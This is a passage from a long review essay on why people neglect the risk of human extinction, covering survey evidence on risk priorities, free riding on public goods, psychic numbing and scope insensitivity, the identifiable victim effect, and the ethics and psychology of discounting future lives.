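| Smoking | 45 | 68 | 1 | 27 | 72 | 35 |
| Asteroid collision | 97 | 95 | 99 | 85 | 94 | 83 |

Americans worried a lot about nuclear war and hardly at all about asteroids, although both could kill enormous numbers of people. Availability explains this difference better than Slovic's account does. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945 and the Cold War kept the threat in people's minds for decades, while nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a city. Slovic's account fits Americans' answers about nuclear war, but it implies that asteroids should frighten people too, because a collision is also catastrophic, involuntary and beyond anyone's personal control.

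Friedman argues that people's priorities depend on moral judgements about who deserves protection and what governments are for. In a nuclear war, somebody attacks people who have done nothing to deserve it, whereas nobody is to blame for an asteroid strike. The same reasoning could explain why people give biological terrorism much higher priority than pandemics, even though both kill by disease. But they also thought biological terrorism could do more harm in a disastrous year, so the comparison doesn't isolate the moral difference.

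When people ranked risks by their harm in a disastrous year, they put asteroids 85th, slightly below arthritis, even though a large enough asteroid would kill every American. Some may have pictured only the kind of bad year they might live through. Others probably treated "extremely unlikely" as "impossible", as Sandman suspects. This is compatible with the 5% estimate for extinction from all causes, because people can take the overall danger seriously while dismissing some of the ways it could happen. Artificial intelligence came 88th for spending, but people took the survey before ChatGPT existed.

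Friedman has strong evidence that Americans don't set their priorities by counting deaths, but less evidence about how they weigh extinction. The question about harm covered the previous year, when asteroids and nuclear war had killed nobody, so the small influence of the answers on priorities doesn't show how much people care about harm on an enormous scale. The harm that risks could do in a disastrous year had no clear influence on priorities when Friedman compared the 100 risks, but it had some in a second analysis that used each individual comparison. He also didn't run an experiment, so some people may have first decided which risks they wanted the government to spend money on, and then called those risks unfair.

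### Safety as a public good

Even someone who judges the risk correctly and cares about it has a reason to do nothing. Safety from extinction is what economists call a public good, because if anyone has it, everyone does, whether or not they helped to provide it.

Suppose again that the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000, and that a worldwide programme could cut it by a tenth. Each person's chance of dying this way would fall by 1 in 100,000. If everyone valued their own life at $10 million, the figure American agencies use, the programme would be worth $100 to each person. If it cost $10 a head, or $80 billion altogether, everyone would gain $90 and so should want it.

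Suppose that contributions are voluntary and that each dollar buys an equal share of the safety. One person's $10 pays for one eight-billionth of the programme and reduces that person's own risk by an amount worth about a millionth of a cent. Someone who keeps their $10 still gets almost the full $100 worth of safety if everyone else pays. Self-interested people therefore keep their money whatever the others do, and the programme never happens, although all of them would be better off with it.

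A smoke alarm is different because the household that pays for it gets most of the benefit. So a person who buys a smoke alarm but gives nothing to prevent extinction may have understood both risks correctly, and may even care somewhat about other people. The $10 contribution brings the world benefits worth $100, so someone who cared about strangers as much as themselves would give it, but few people care that much.

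Governments can solve the problem within a country by taxing everyone, but they face the same problem with one another. The United States has about 340 million people, or roughly 4% of the world's population. The programme's benefits to the world are ten times its cost, so if the United States paid for part of it alone, Americans would get back about $4 worth of safety for every $10 they spent. A government acting only for its own citizens would refuse, even though the world as a whole would gain. The benefits to the world would have to be about 24 times the cost before Americans got back what they spent.

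If this is what holds people back, we would expect them to do little on their own but support measures that make everyone contribute. That fits much of what people told Coleman's team. They wanted the world to spend far more on preventing extinction, and thought governments could do much more about it than ordinary citizens. It also fits a smaller survey in which Friedman asked 500 people about the reasons for their judgements. Respondents were more likely to hold the government responsible for reducing a risk when it affected many citizens and when people couldn't protect themselves without public help.

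But free riding can't explain why people ranked extinction low when Coleman asked what society should prioritise, or why they put asteroids 97th for government spending. Nobody in either survey had to contribute alone, and a person who wanted the protection could have asked for it without paying more than others. These answers need an explanation based on how people see the danger or how they value preventing it.

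### The tragedy of the uncommons

Economists often compare public goods to a shared pasture, where each herder gains by adding another cow but all of them suffer when the grass runs out. This is the tragedy of the commons. A village that has ruined its pasture once can learn from it and agree on limits. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that rare catastrophes pose a different problem, because people can't learn from experience how to prevent something that has never happened or that they wouldn't survive.

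Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, gives three reasons why societies neglect catastrophic risks. People have no examples to draw on, they become numb to very large numbers of deaths, and the law does little to deter those who create the danger. A company that might have to pay for an oil spill has a reason to be careful, but the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

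Wiener thinks experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. This reverses a common complaint among writers on risk, that the public is more afraid than the experts, as with nuclear power in 1979. The evidence on extinction only partly supports Wiener. Ordinary Americans and specialists gave similar estimates of how likely extinction is, but people devoted to preventing it, who aren't necessarily experts, were much more likely than the public to think it uniquely bad.

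Wiener argues for acting early against catastrophic risks because we can't learn from experience with them, a reason that doesn't depend on how worried anyone is. He thinks this justifies precaution better than the usual reason, uncertainty, because with many uncertain risks we can make mistakes and learn from them. He also warns that precautions can create new dangers that could be just as catastrophic. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth might also be able to steer one towards it.

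### What stops people from taking precautions

In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, Sandman gives five reasons why people don't take precautions against extinction. Three are that they think it too unlikely to worry about, feel that nothing they do would help, and don't see it as their responsibility. The public-good calculation partly supports the second of these, since one person's effort makes almost no difference to their own safety. But Sandman is describing a broader belief, held by many people, that even governments can't solve these problems because of international rivalry or human nature. People who believe this would see no point in a tax to pay for prevention either. Most of the Americans in Coleman's survey, however, thought that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

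His fourth reason is denial. Some people are so frightened that they stop thinking about the danger, like women who don't check for lumps because they are terrified of breast cancer. Sandman believes that many people underestimated the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War because they couldn't bear to think about it. In a survey, someone in denial could look exactly like someone who doesn't care, since both would call the danger remote. But a frightening warning might make the person who doesn't care take the danger seriously, while the person in denial would try even harder not to think about it. Researchers could test this by measuring people's fear before giving them the warning.

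The fifth reason is that people dislike the precautions more than they fear the catastrophe. When Sandman campaigned to freeze the production of nuclear weapons in the 1980s, many people agreed that the arms race could end in disaster but were more afraid of Soviet domination. He thinks people who don't want to give up their cars, or who distrust government, have a similar motive to decide that climate change isn't very serious. People who already favour strict regulation have the opposite motive, because they would want the remedies even if the climate were stable.

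Party differences in Friedman's survey fit this explanation. Democrats ranked climate change 6th for government spending and Republicans ranked it 69th, even though the two parties were about equally good at judging which risks kill more people. But Republicans may also have ranked it lower for spending because they think it is less the government's job. They ranked it 33rd for government responsibility, while Democrats ranked it 13th.

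## Why does concern not rise in step with the number of victims?

People who are upset to hear of one death are not a thousand times as upset to hear of a thousand. Psychologists call this weakening of feeling per victim psychic numbing. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton used the term in 1967 for survivors of Hiroshima, who said they very quickly stopped feeling anything. *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* (Slovic, 2006) uses it to explain why kind people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person ignore mass murder. If Slovic is right, numbing should be worst for extinction, which would have more victims than any other disaster.

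### The curve

The idea comes from research on the senses. One candle makes a big difference in a dark room, and hardly any in a room where a hundred candles are already burning. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, suggested that people respond to deaths in much the same way. In its simplest form, the rule is

felt value = N^β

where N is the number of deaths and β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1. If β were 1, every death would add the same amount. If β is 0.5, felt value is the square root of N, so four times as many deaths feel only twice as bad.

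With β at 0.5, the first death raises felt value from 0 to 1. Seven billion deaths have a felt value of about 83,666 and eight billion about 89,443, so the extra billion deaths feel about 5,777 times as bad as the first one. On average, each of those billion people counts for about six millionths as much as the first person to die.

β was 0.32 in an experiment on how people perceive death tolls in wars, which Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite. At that value, the last billion deaths add only about as much as a war that killed 400,000 people would on its own. A war that kills nine times as many people as another feels about twice as big. (The paper says three times, but that would need a β of 0.5.) But when the researchers presented the same totals as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99 and the numbing almost disappeared.

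Christopher Olivola, in an article for the British Academy, suggests that concern may rise more slowly as death tolls grow because we judge each toll by comparing it with others we have come across, and most deadly events kill only a few people. A bus crash that kills 20 people is worse than most accidents in the news, so the step from 2 deaths to 20 seems large. A disaster that kills 200,000 is worse than almost anything we remember, so 2 million doesn't seem much worse. If this is right, people in countries used to mass deaths should respond differently from people in Britain, where even a medium-sized disaster is shocking. Concern should also barely rise beyond the 60 million deaths of the Second World War, because nobody has a larger disaster to compare with.

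On a curve like N^β, more deaths always feel worse. Some psychologists make the stronger claim that total compassion can fall as the number of victims grows. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* explains that compassion levels off in some studies and declines in others. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, also treats the decline as more than insensitivity. With β between 0.32 and 0.5, eight children in danger should upset people two to three times as much as one child, but if compassion collapses, the eight should upset them less than the one. With numbing alone, people would still be more upset by the end of humanity than by any smaller disaster. If compassion collapses, they might care less about that than about one girl in a well.

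### Saving the same number from a bigger disaster

Fetherstonhaugh's team asked 162 students about sending a water-purification plane to camps of Rwandan refugees, many of whom had a waterborne disease. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. In a camp of 11,000 that was 45% of the people with the disease, and in a camp of 250,000 it was 2%. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They chose to send the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59%. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

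In another experiment, 165 students imagined running a medical charity and said how many lives a year a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. They answered for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. For 65% of them, the number rose with the death toll, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. By those standards, the charity should fund a treatment that saves 10,000 people from the disease that kills 15,000, but reject one that saves 50,000 from the disease that kills 290,000. Another 28% asked for the same number each time, typically 100.

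The students did much better when they could compare treatments. When they saw three side by side, with the number of deaths each would prevent, most ranked them by lives saved, and only about 16% by the percentage saved.

In these experiments, people's judgements of how much good a rescue would do depended heavily on how much of the problem it solved. People might therefore see great benefit in a programme that was certain to prevent extinction, because it would save everyone at risk, just as a rescuer does by reaching the only child in a well. But most real projects would lower the risk only slightly, and people could easily think those do too little to matter.

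### Birds and lakes

Researchers call it scope insensitivity when people's answers barely change with the amount at stake. The best-known example is in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), for which Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the group given the largest number offered only 10% more than the group given the smallest, for a hundred times as many birds.

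Exxon paid for the research after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when it expected officials to use a similar survey to estimate the damage from the spill. Kevin Boyle, a member of the research team, later wrote that Exxon did not influence which topics the team studied or how it studied them. He explained that the team chose the three numbers to match the range of bird deaths in real spills. Still, Exxon stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable.

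Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames badly designed surveys. People may doubt that a programme will deliver what it promises, or they may see a small project as a symbol of a larger one. They may also reject a distinction that makes no sense to them. Suppose that five endangered species live in one habitat, and a survey asks what people would pay to buy the habitat and protect two of them. Buying it would protect all five, so it is reasonable to offer the same amount for two species as for five. The bird survey gave the deaths as a share of all the birds (much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2%) as well as a number, and anyone who went by the percentages would have seen little difference.

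Carson points to more than 30 experiments in which separate groups valued different amounts of the same thing, and argues that well-designed surveys can generally avoid insensitivity to the amount. He also rechecked the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's famous claim that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that people would pay 50% more.

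But 50% more is still very little for a whole province's lakes. Carson's test is whether people will pay more for more of a good, and he notes that economic theory doesn't specify how much more. People can therefore pass the test and still be numb to large numbers. Money is also a poor measure of concern because budgets are limited. We can't expect somebody who would give $80 to save 2,000 birds to give $8,000 to save 200,000, however much they care.

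Economists still disagree about these surveys, and Whitehead (2024) was disputing the method with Desvousges more than thirty years after the bird study. In *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999), separate groups offered significantly more for a larger set of protected wildlife than for part of it, but people who valued both did not offer significantly more for the larger set. In the medical charity experiment, by contrast, comparing the options made people more sensitive to numbers.

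### One child or millions

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl from Mali, and promised that donations would go to her. Others gave statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans. People who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, while those who read the statistics gave $1.17. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect.

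Half of the participants had first read a short lesson about the effect. They gave $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics, so learning about the inconsistency made people more consistent by making them less generous to Rokia. In a later experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's letter cut the average donation from $2.38 to $1.43. These results should worry anyone who hopes to make people care about extinction by teaching them about their biases. Coleman's team trained people in expected value, and that didn't raise the priority they gave to extinction either.

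Even taken at face value, the experiment can't show that people gave less because there were more victims. Rokia had a name, a face and a story, and donors knew exactly whom they would help, while the statistics described no particular person.

*Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated two of the experiments in a large online study and found no sign of the effect. Whether the victim was identifiable explained at most about 0.3% of the variation in donations, compared with about 6% in the first experiment by Small and colleagues. FORRT's public record of replications lists this as the only attempt to repeat the original study and marks it as failed. One important difference is that people in the new study said what they would give, whereas the original participants gave real money.

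*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* repeated a different classic experiment with 2,003 Americans and found that people were no more willing to give to one identified victim than to one unidentified victim. In 2016, before either replication, a meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley had put the average correlation between identifying a victim and helping at 0.05. An effect that small can't explain much of why people neglect extinction, even though its future victims can't be identified.

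### Choosing not to feel

Cameron and Payne suggested in *Escaping Affect* (2011) that compassion might fall as the number of victims rises because people hold it back. They showed 120 students photographs of either one child or eight children from Darfur, with their names and ages, and told half the students that they would later be asked how much they would donate. Students who didn't expect this question felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who did felt slightly less for eight, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

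In a second experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they were. Only those who were good at controlling their emotions were clearly less upset when they saw more children. Cameron and Payne then told some of another 112 students to stay detached and the rest to let themselves feel any emotions that arose. In the second half of the minute, the detached students were more upset about one child than about eight, while the others showed no clear difference.

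The results suggest that people can feel more for eight children than for one, but sometimes stop themselves. If our emotions simply couldn't respond to groups, it shouldn't matter whether we expect to be asked for money or are told to stay detached. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the samples were small and several results only just reached statistical significance. In the last experiment, students who saw eight children were not clearly less upset when told to stay detached than when told to feel.

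Surveys about extinction usually ask for opinions, not money, so people have little financial reason to hold back their feelings. They may have more reason when a campaigner asks for a donation. Sandman's account of denial is similar, except that people in denial are avoiding fear for themselves.

### From eight children to eight billion people

Yudkowsky applied this research to extinction early on, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, which he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. He used the bird study as an example of what he called scope neglect. The worst catastrophes in recorded history killed tens of millions of people. Much larger death tolls, such as 500 million, and above all human extinction, seemed to him to trigger a "different mode of thinking". He wrote that people who would never dream of hurting a child hear of such a risk and say that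 maybe humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

Numbing is gradual, so it wouldn't make people start thinking differently at some particular death toll. Yudkowsky suggested that such a change happens, but he offered this as an observation and had no experiment to support it. Coleman's surveys have since shown that only a small minority think extinction would be good.

Later writers have often repeated the numbing argument without testing it. In *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?*, Quist draws on Bryan Walsh's book *End Times* (2019) to argue that numbing makes people ignore threats to humanity, and that people are even more numb to the suffering of future people. He cites Slovic's work on sympathy for people in need, but no experiment on extinction.

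The argument relies on experiments on compassion that asked people who were safe about other people in danger, but nobody would be safe in an extinction. Feeling less for each stranger needn't weaken people's fear for themselves and their families. Even somebody who felt nothing for the rest of humanity would have the "selfish" reason for prevention that Jones calculated.

Another problem is that the curve's results depend on whether people count the dead or the survivors. Suppose that β is 0.5 and a war kills 99% of humanity. If people count the dead, killing the last 1% as well adds only about 0.5% of the total felt loss. If they count survivors, the last 1% still hold a tenth of humanity's original felt value, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. Their deaths then account for 10% of the total loss, about twenty times as much.

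Schubert's experiments don't settle whether numbing affects how people see extinction. Without prompting, most of his participants saw the first 80% of deaths as a greater loss than the last 20%. People who are numb to large numbers might well see it that way, but so would people who count every death equally.

In a better test, researchers would ask separate groups about a disaster that kills a thousand people, a million, a billion or everyone, and tell all participants to imagine being among the dead. They could then measure participants' fear, their compassion and the priority they give to prevention. If compassion levelled off but priority kept rising, numbing towards strangers would be a poor explanation for the low priority people give to preventing extinction.

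## How far does distance in time lower concern, and when is that justified?

Someone who would cancel a holiday to prevent a disaster next month might do nothing to prevent the same disaster if it were two centuries away. Economists describe this with a discount rate, the percentage by which an outcome loses weight for each year of delay. Over centuries, a small difference in the rate hugely changes how much an outcome counts. Whether any rate above zero is justified depends on the reason for discounting.

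### Two ways to discount

The standard formula is exponential:

D(t) = 1 / (1 + r)^t

Here t is the number of years until the outcome, r is the yearly discount rate, and D(t) is the outcome's weight compared with the same outcome today.

Suppose a disaster will kill a billion people in 200 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, each of those deaths counts about 1/369 as much as a death today, so the disaster counts as about 2.7 million deaths now. At 0.1% a year, it counts as about 819 million. At 3%, a billion deaths 700 years away count about as much as one death today.

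With exponential discounting, every year of delay takes off the same percentage. People's choices often follow a different pattern. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, describe an experiment in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years. These imply yearly rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, so people seemed far more impatient about the next month than about the next decade. A hyperbolic formula fits such answers better:

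D(t) = 1 / (1 + at)

The number a sets how steeply the weight falls at first. If a is 0.03, an outcome next year has the same weight as at a 3% exponential rate, but the billion deaths in 200 years count as 143 million instead of 2.7 million.

People who discount hyperbolically can change their minds just because time passes. They may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but still take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Such a person could sincerely plan to start donating next year to prevent extinction, then put it off again when next year comes.

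Applying the hyperbolic formula to centuries would be risky, though. When Frederick and his co-authors compared studies and left out those covering a year or less, they found no sign that the discount rate kept falling with longer delays.

### Where the rate comes from

Economists often build up a discount rate with the Ramsey rule, which goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

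The first term, δ (delta), is the rate at which wellbeing itself counts for less the later it occurs. In the second term, g is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes, and η (eta) describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. With δ at 1%, η at 1 and g at 2%, the discount rate is 3%.

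Two thirds of that 3% comes from the expectation that our descendants will be richer. This is a good reason to spend less on making them richer, but a weak one for caring less about whether they die. A large income wouldn't make a woman's death in an epidemic in 2226 any less of a loss to her. Without the wealth term, the rate in this example falls to 1%, and the billion deaths count as much as 137 million deaths today.

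Rendall argues in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy* that even for money, we shouldn't simply treat the future as better off, because it may be richer on average and still contain disasters that leave people poorer than we are. Suppose there is a 95% chance that our descendants will be twice as rich as we are, and a 5% chance that a catastrophe leaves them with a tenth of our income. On average they will be about 1.9 times as rich, so if η is 1, an extra pound for them seems to be worth about 53p to us. But that pound would be worth 50p if they are twice as rich and £10 in the catastrophe. Weighted by probability, it is worth about 98p, so the wealth discount almost vanishes.

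That leaves δ, which usually combines two very different things. One is pure time preference, or impatience, which means caring less about something merely because it comes later. The other is the chance that nobody will be alive by then.

### The chance that nobody will be there

Suppose a government could store medicines that would save a million people from an epidemic in 200 years. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out in any given year, there is an 18% chance that nobody will be left to take them, so the store would save about 819,000 lives on average. The government can discount the benefit by 18% for this reason and still care as much about a life in 200 years as about one today.

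A hazard rate is the yearly chance of extinction, given that it hasn't happened yet. The Stern Review assumes a rate of 0.1% in its modelling, which *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes implies barely a 90% chance of surviving a century.

A hazard rate is a reason to discount benefits that may never arrive, but not to ignore the hazard itself. Someone who thinks they might die in a car crash has a reason to save a little less for retirement, but also to wear a seat belt. Similarly, a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction makes the stored medicines less valuable, but halving that risk would raise humanity's chance of lasting 200 years from 82% to 90%.

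People who want to prevent extinction for the sake of the distant future face a more serious difficulty. If the yearly risk of extinction is otherwise constant, removing it for one year adds an average of only one year to humanity's future, whether the risk is high or low. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, and removing the risk for one year has a 0.1% chance of saving that future. At 1%, the chance is ten times higher, but humanity can expect to last only about 100 years, so the average gain is the same.

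The philosopher David Thorstad thinks extinction risk poses a major challenge to longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be one of our main priorities. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that he is wrong. The value of reducing the risk now depends a lot on whether it will fall later. Removing a 1% risk of extinction this year gains humanity one more year on average if the risk would stay at 1% every year, but 100 years if it would fall to 0.01% from next year on.

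The philosopher Toby Ord proposes that we discount only by the chance of catastrophe, and let the discount rate change over time. He thinks the danger is unusually high now but could become much lower if we get through the next few centuries. *The discount rate is not zero* accepts that humanity could become resilient to natural dangers such as asteroids, but says it is unrealistic to expect the total risk to reach zero.

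### Does the threat of extinction make people impatient?

People who expect to die soon have less reason to save for later, and the same might be true of people who expect everyone to die. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine which of these prospects should make people more impatient. The study had no participants or data, so it doesn't measure how large either effect is in real life.

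In the model, m is a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and M is humanity's yearly chance of extinction. People who care only about themselves multiply the value of anything that happens next year by

(1 − m)(1 − M)

because they will enjoy it only if they survive both dangers. If m is 1% and M is 0.1%, the result is about 0.989, a discount rate of 1.1%. Dying alone and dying with everyone else are equally good reasons for this person to be impatient.

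People who care about their descendants as much as about themselves have less reason to worry about their own risk of death, m, because their children can enjoy what they don't live to enjoy. If births exactly replace deaths, the weight of next year is 1 − M, and the discount rate drops to 0.1%. The risk of extinction, M, remains because having children doesn't protect against it. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" case, in which only copies of the gene count. A child carries only about half of each parent's genes, so births only partly make up for deaths.

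In each version, a rise in M increases impatience at least as much as an equal rise in m. Growiec and Prettner conclude that, paradoxically, the greater the danger of extinction, the less incentive people have to invest in preventing it.

This is too strong, because the incentive to remove an immediate risk stays the same or grows as the danger increases. In the version where people care about their descendants and births replace deaths, removing the extinction risk for one year gains one year on average, however high the risk is. For a selfish person with a 1% annual chance of dying from ordinary causes, it gains about a month of life if the extinction risk is 0.1% a year, and about six months if it is 1%.

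The paradox is more convincing for slow remedies. If a research programme needs 50 years before it makes anyone safer, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving long enough to benefit if the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, but only a 61% chance if it is 1%. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk. But hardly anyone would pay for prevention without believing it would lower the risk, so the exception covers most of the cases that matter.

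The effect on people's behaviour is also likely to be small. The median American estimate of a 5% risk this century comes to about 0.05% a year, which would add only 0.05 percentage points to a person's discount rate. In a review of experiments cited by Growiec and Prettner, individuals' average discount rate was about 33% a year.

### Should later people count for less?

Pure time preference is the most controversial part of the discount rate. In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou blamed it on a defective "telescopic faculty" that makes future pleasures look smaller than they are (quoted in Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue). Even if it is an illusion, a man who spends his savings at 30 is the one who goes without at 60, whereas if he discounts the lives of people in 2226, the consequences fall on others. Partly for this reason, Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*,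 treats discounting one's own future and discounting other people's as separate problems, and an argument for the first doesn't automatically support the second.

Pure time preference seems even stranger when we imagine people in the past applying it to us. At 3% a year, someone in 1826 should have thought one death that year as bad as 369 deaths in 2026. Few people today would agree that their deaths matter so little because they were born later. This objection assumes that what happens to later people matters morally, and it leaves open whether we can harm people who don't exist yet.

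One reply is that we are allowed to care more about some people than others. Most of us think it is fine for parents to spend more on their own children than on strangers' children. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, points out that we know and love some of the people alive now and couldn't replace them, whereas nobody would think it a tragedy if different people with equally good lives were born in the future instead.

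Partiality toward people close to us can justify less concern for later generations, but not a fixed yearly discount. Our grandchildren are closer to us than our great-great-grandchildren will be, but someone born in 300 years is no more a stranger than someone born in 200. Concern should therefore fall over the first few generations and then level off. Most people alive today are strangers to us too, so partiality gives no reason to save a stranger in another country now rather than a stranger in 2226.

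Another reply is that if people behave as though the future matters less, governments that act for them should discount it too, because economists have no business correcting the public. But people's behaviour doesn't point to one rate. Frederick and his co-authors report studies of how buyers weigh the price of household appliances against later electricity bills. The implied discount rates were 17% to 20% for air conditioners and 138% for freezers. Studies of people who accept riskier jobs for higher pay have found rates of about 2% and about 11% from the same data.

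When the American armed forces offered more than 60,000 people a choice between a lump sum and yearly payments, over 90% of enlisted personnel took the lump sum. A typical choice was between $22,283 at once and $3,714 a year for 18 years. Preferring the lump sum implies a discount rate above 17.5%, while the interest rate at the time was 7%. But many of them may have needed the money, and none of them was choosing between their own life and someone else's.

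People probably also discount catastrophes less steeply than their choices about money suggest. According to Frederick and colleagues, people generally discount losses less than gains and large amounts less than small ones. In many studies, a substantial share of people prefer to take a loss now rather than later. Mass death is a very large loss, so if the same patterns hold for lives, delay should reduce concern about it less than it reduces the appeal of receiving $15.

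### What people say about future lives

People may not care less about the future than about the present. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that they care more. He said that nobody treats it as an emergency that everyone now alive will eventually die, but we are horrified by the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no more children are born.

Hiller replies that people in the novel face both losses at once. He compares them to a traveller crossing a desert whose only food is apples and oranges. The traveller can bear losing the apples if the oranges remain, but will die if the oranges are lost too. That doesn't make oranges more valuable than apples, because the traveller could just as easily have lost the oranges first. Hiller thinks philosophers should use social science to find out how much people value future generations.

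Early surveys suggested that people value future lives much less than present ones. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, questioned 3,000 households and found that people gave more importance to saving lives today. One question compared 100 deaths this year with 200 deaths in 50 years. Someone who thinks these equally bad has a discount rate of about 1.4%. But someone who values future lives equally might give the same answer because they doubt what a programme could deliver in 50 years.

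Frederick later asked 401 people several versions of such questions. The apparent value of future lives varied greatly with the wording, because the versions differed in which considerations, such as uncertainty, they brought to mind. In many versions, people showed no preference for the present generation. So a discount rate from one survey question may be weak evidence of whether people care less about later generations.

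Wording makes just as much difference with money. When Frederick and a colleague asked how much in 30 years would be as good as $100 today, the median answer was $10,000. When they asked how much today would be as good as $100 in 30 years, it was $50. A dollar in 30 years is worth one cent today by the first answer and 50 cents by the second.

*The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies in which 5,095 Americans chose between saving fewer people now and possibly saving more people in the future. As the chance of saving the future people fell, participants increasingly chose to save people now, and this tendency was stronger when the future people belonged to more distant generations.

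Some discounting of future benefits is reasonable when they are uncertain. A 5% chance of saving ten people saves half a person on average, so it is reasonable to save one person for certain instead. But a 50% chance of saving ten saves five on average, whether they live now or in a century. People who turn down that chance only when the ten live in a century are either discounting for the date itself or doubting that the chance is really 50%.

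People don't always put their own generation first when they consider public policy. *Do people favour policies that protect future generations* reports on a representative survey of nearly 10,000 British people about policies to save lives and protect against floods. Only a minority chose the policy that was best for their own generation.

People are less generous about some real policies. In Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues' *How much do we value future generations*, most respondents in four countries said they cared about future generations, and many were willing to accept a somewhat lower standard of living to help them. Yet many didn't support reducing global warming or their country's national debt if doing so would make people alive today somewhat worse off. They may care about future people but doubt that these policies would help them, which is different from discounting the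 future.

### Do distant dangers seem abstract?

Psychologists have also suggested that delay changes how people think about an event. People think of a holiday next year as a rest in the sun, but when it is a week away they think about packing and train times. Construal level theory extends this idea beyond time and holds that the more remote something seems, the more abstractly people think about it. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who developed the theory, count four kinds of distance. *Anxiety and Worry about Six Categories of Climate Change Impacts* quotes their summary, in which psychological distance depends on when an event occurs, where it occurs, to whom it occurs, and whether it occurs at all.

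Human extinction would happen everywhere and to everyone, so neither physical nor social distance should make it seem remote. It seems remote mainly because people expect it to happen far in the future, if ever. If people worry less about abstract dangers, this could explain why they accept that extinction is possible without feeling much alarm.

Nobody has tested the link between distance and concern as thoroughly for extinction as for climate change. *Climate Change From a Distance* (2019) cites several studies in which people who saw climate change as more distant were less concerned about it. Campaigners and governments have often concluded that they should make the problem feel closer, for instance by talking about heatwaves in people's own towns instead of polar bears.

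Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) argue in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* that the evidence for that advice is weaker than many people think. They examined 27 opinion polls, along with studies of how distance relates to action. Reynolds (2024), in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?*, reports that in 12 of the polls, consistent majorities thought climate change was already happening or would start within a few years. In one poll, 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents said it was affecting their everyday lives. In a British poll, only 21% said it had already affected them significantly, but that is a more demanding question.

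In some studies, people who saw climate change as distant were less likely to act or to support climate policies. In others, distance made no difference, and in a few, those who saw it as distant were more willing to act. This inconsistency suggests that remoteness is not the main obstacle to action. Reynolds describes people who expected serious consequences for society but mild ones for themselves, and who strongly supported climate policies, especially when they thought developing countries would suffer. That fits Wang's finding that support for policy is more closely associated with judgements about society than with personal fear.

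Experiments can test whether making climate change seem closer has any effect, which correlations can't show. Van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed 30 such experiments and found little evidence that making it seem closer reliably increases action. The psychologist Ben Newell, who discusses the review in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), gives an example in which people watched videos about either local or distant effects of climate change. The two groups did not differ in how strongly they intended to help the environment.

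Such a result could mean that distance doesn't affect what people do, or that the videos didn't make climate change feel any closer and so couldn't test whether closeness matters. The second explanation is plausible because the experiments in *Whose house is on fire* had inconsistent effects on how distant climate change seemed. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* (2025), a study of hikers affected by wildfires, also finds little support in earlier research for reducing distance on its own.

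Newell would rather see campaigns convince people that they can do something and that it will work, and see governments make those actions cheaper and easier. This is close to Sandman's explanation of why people do nothing about extinction.

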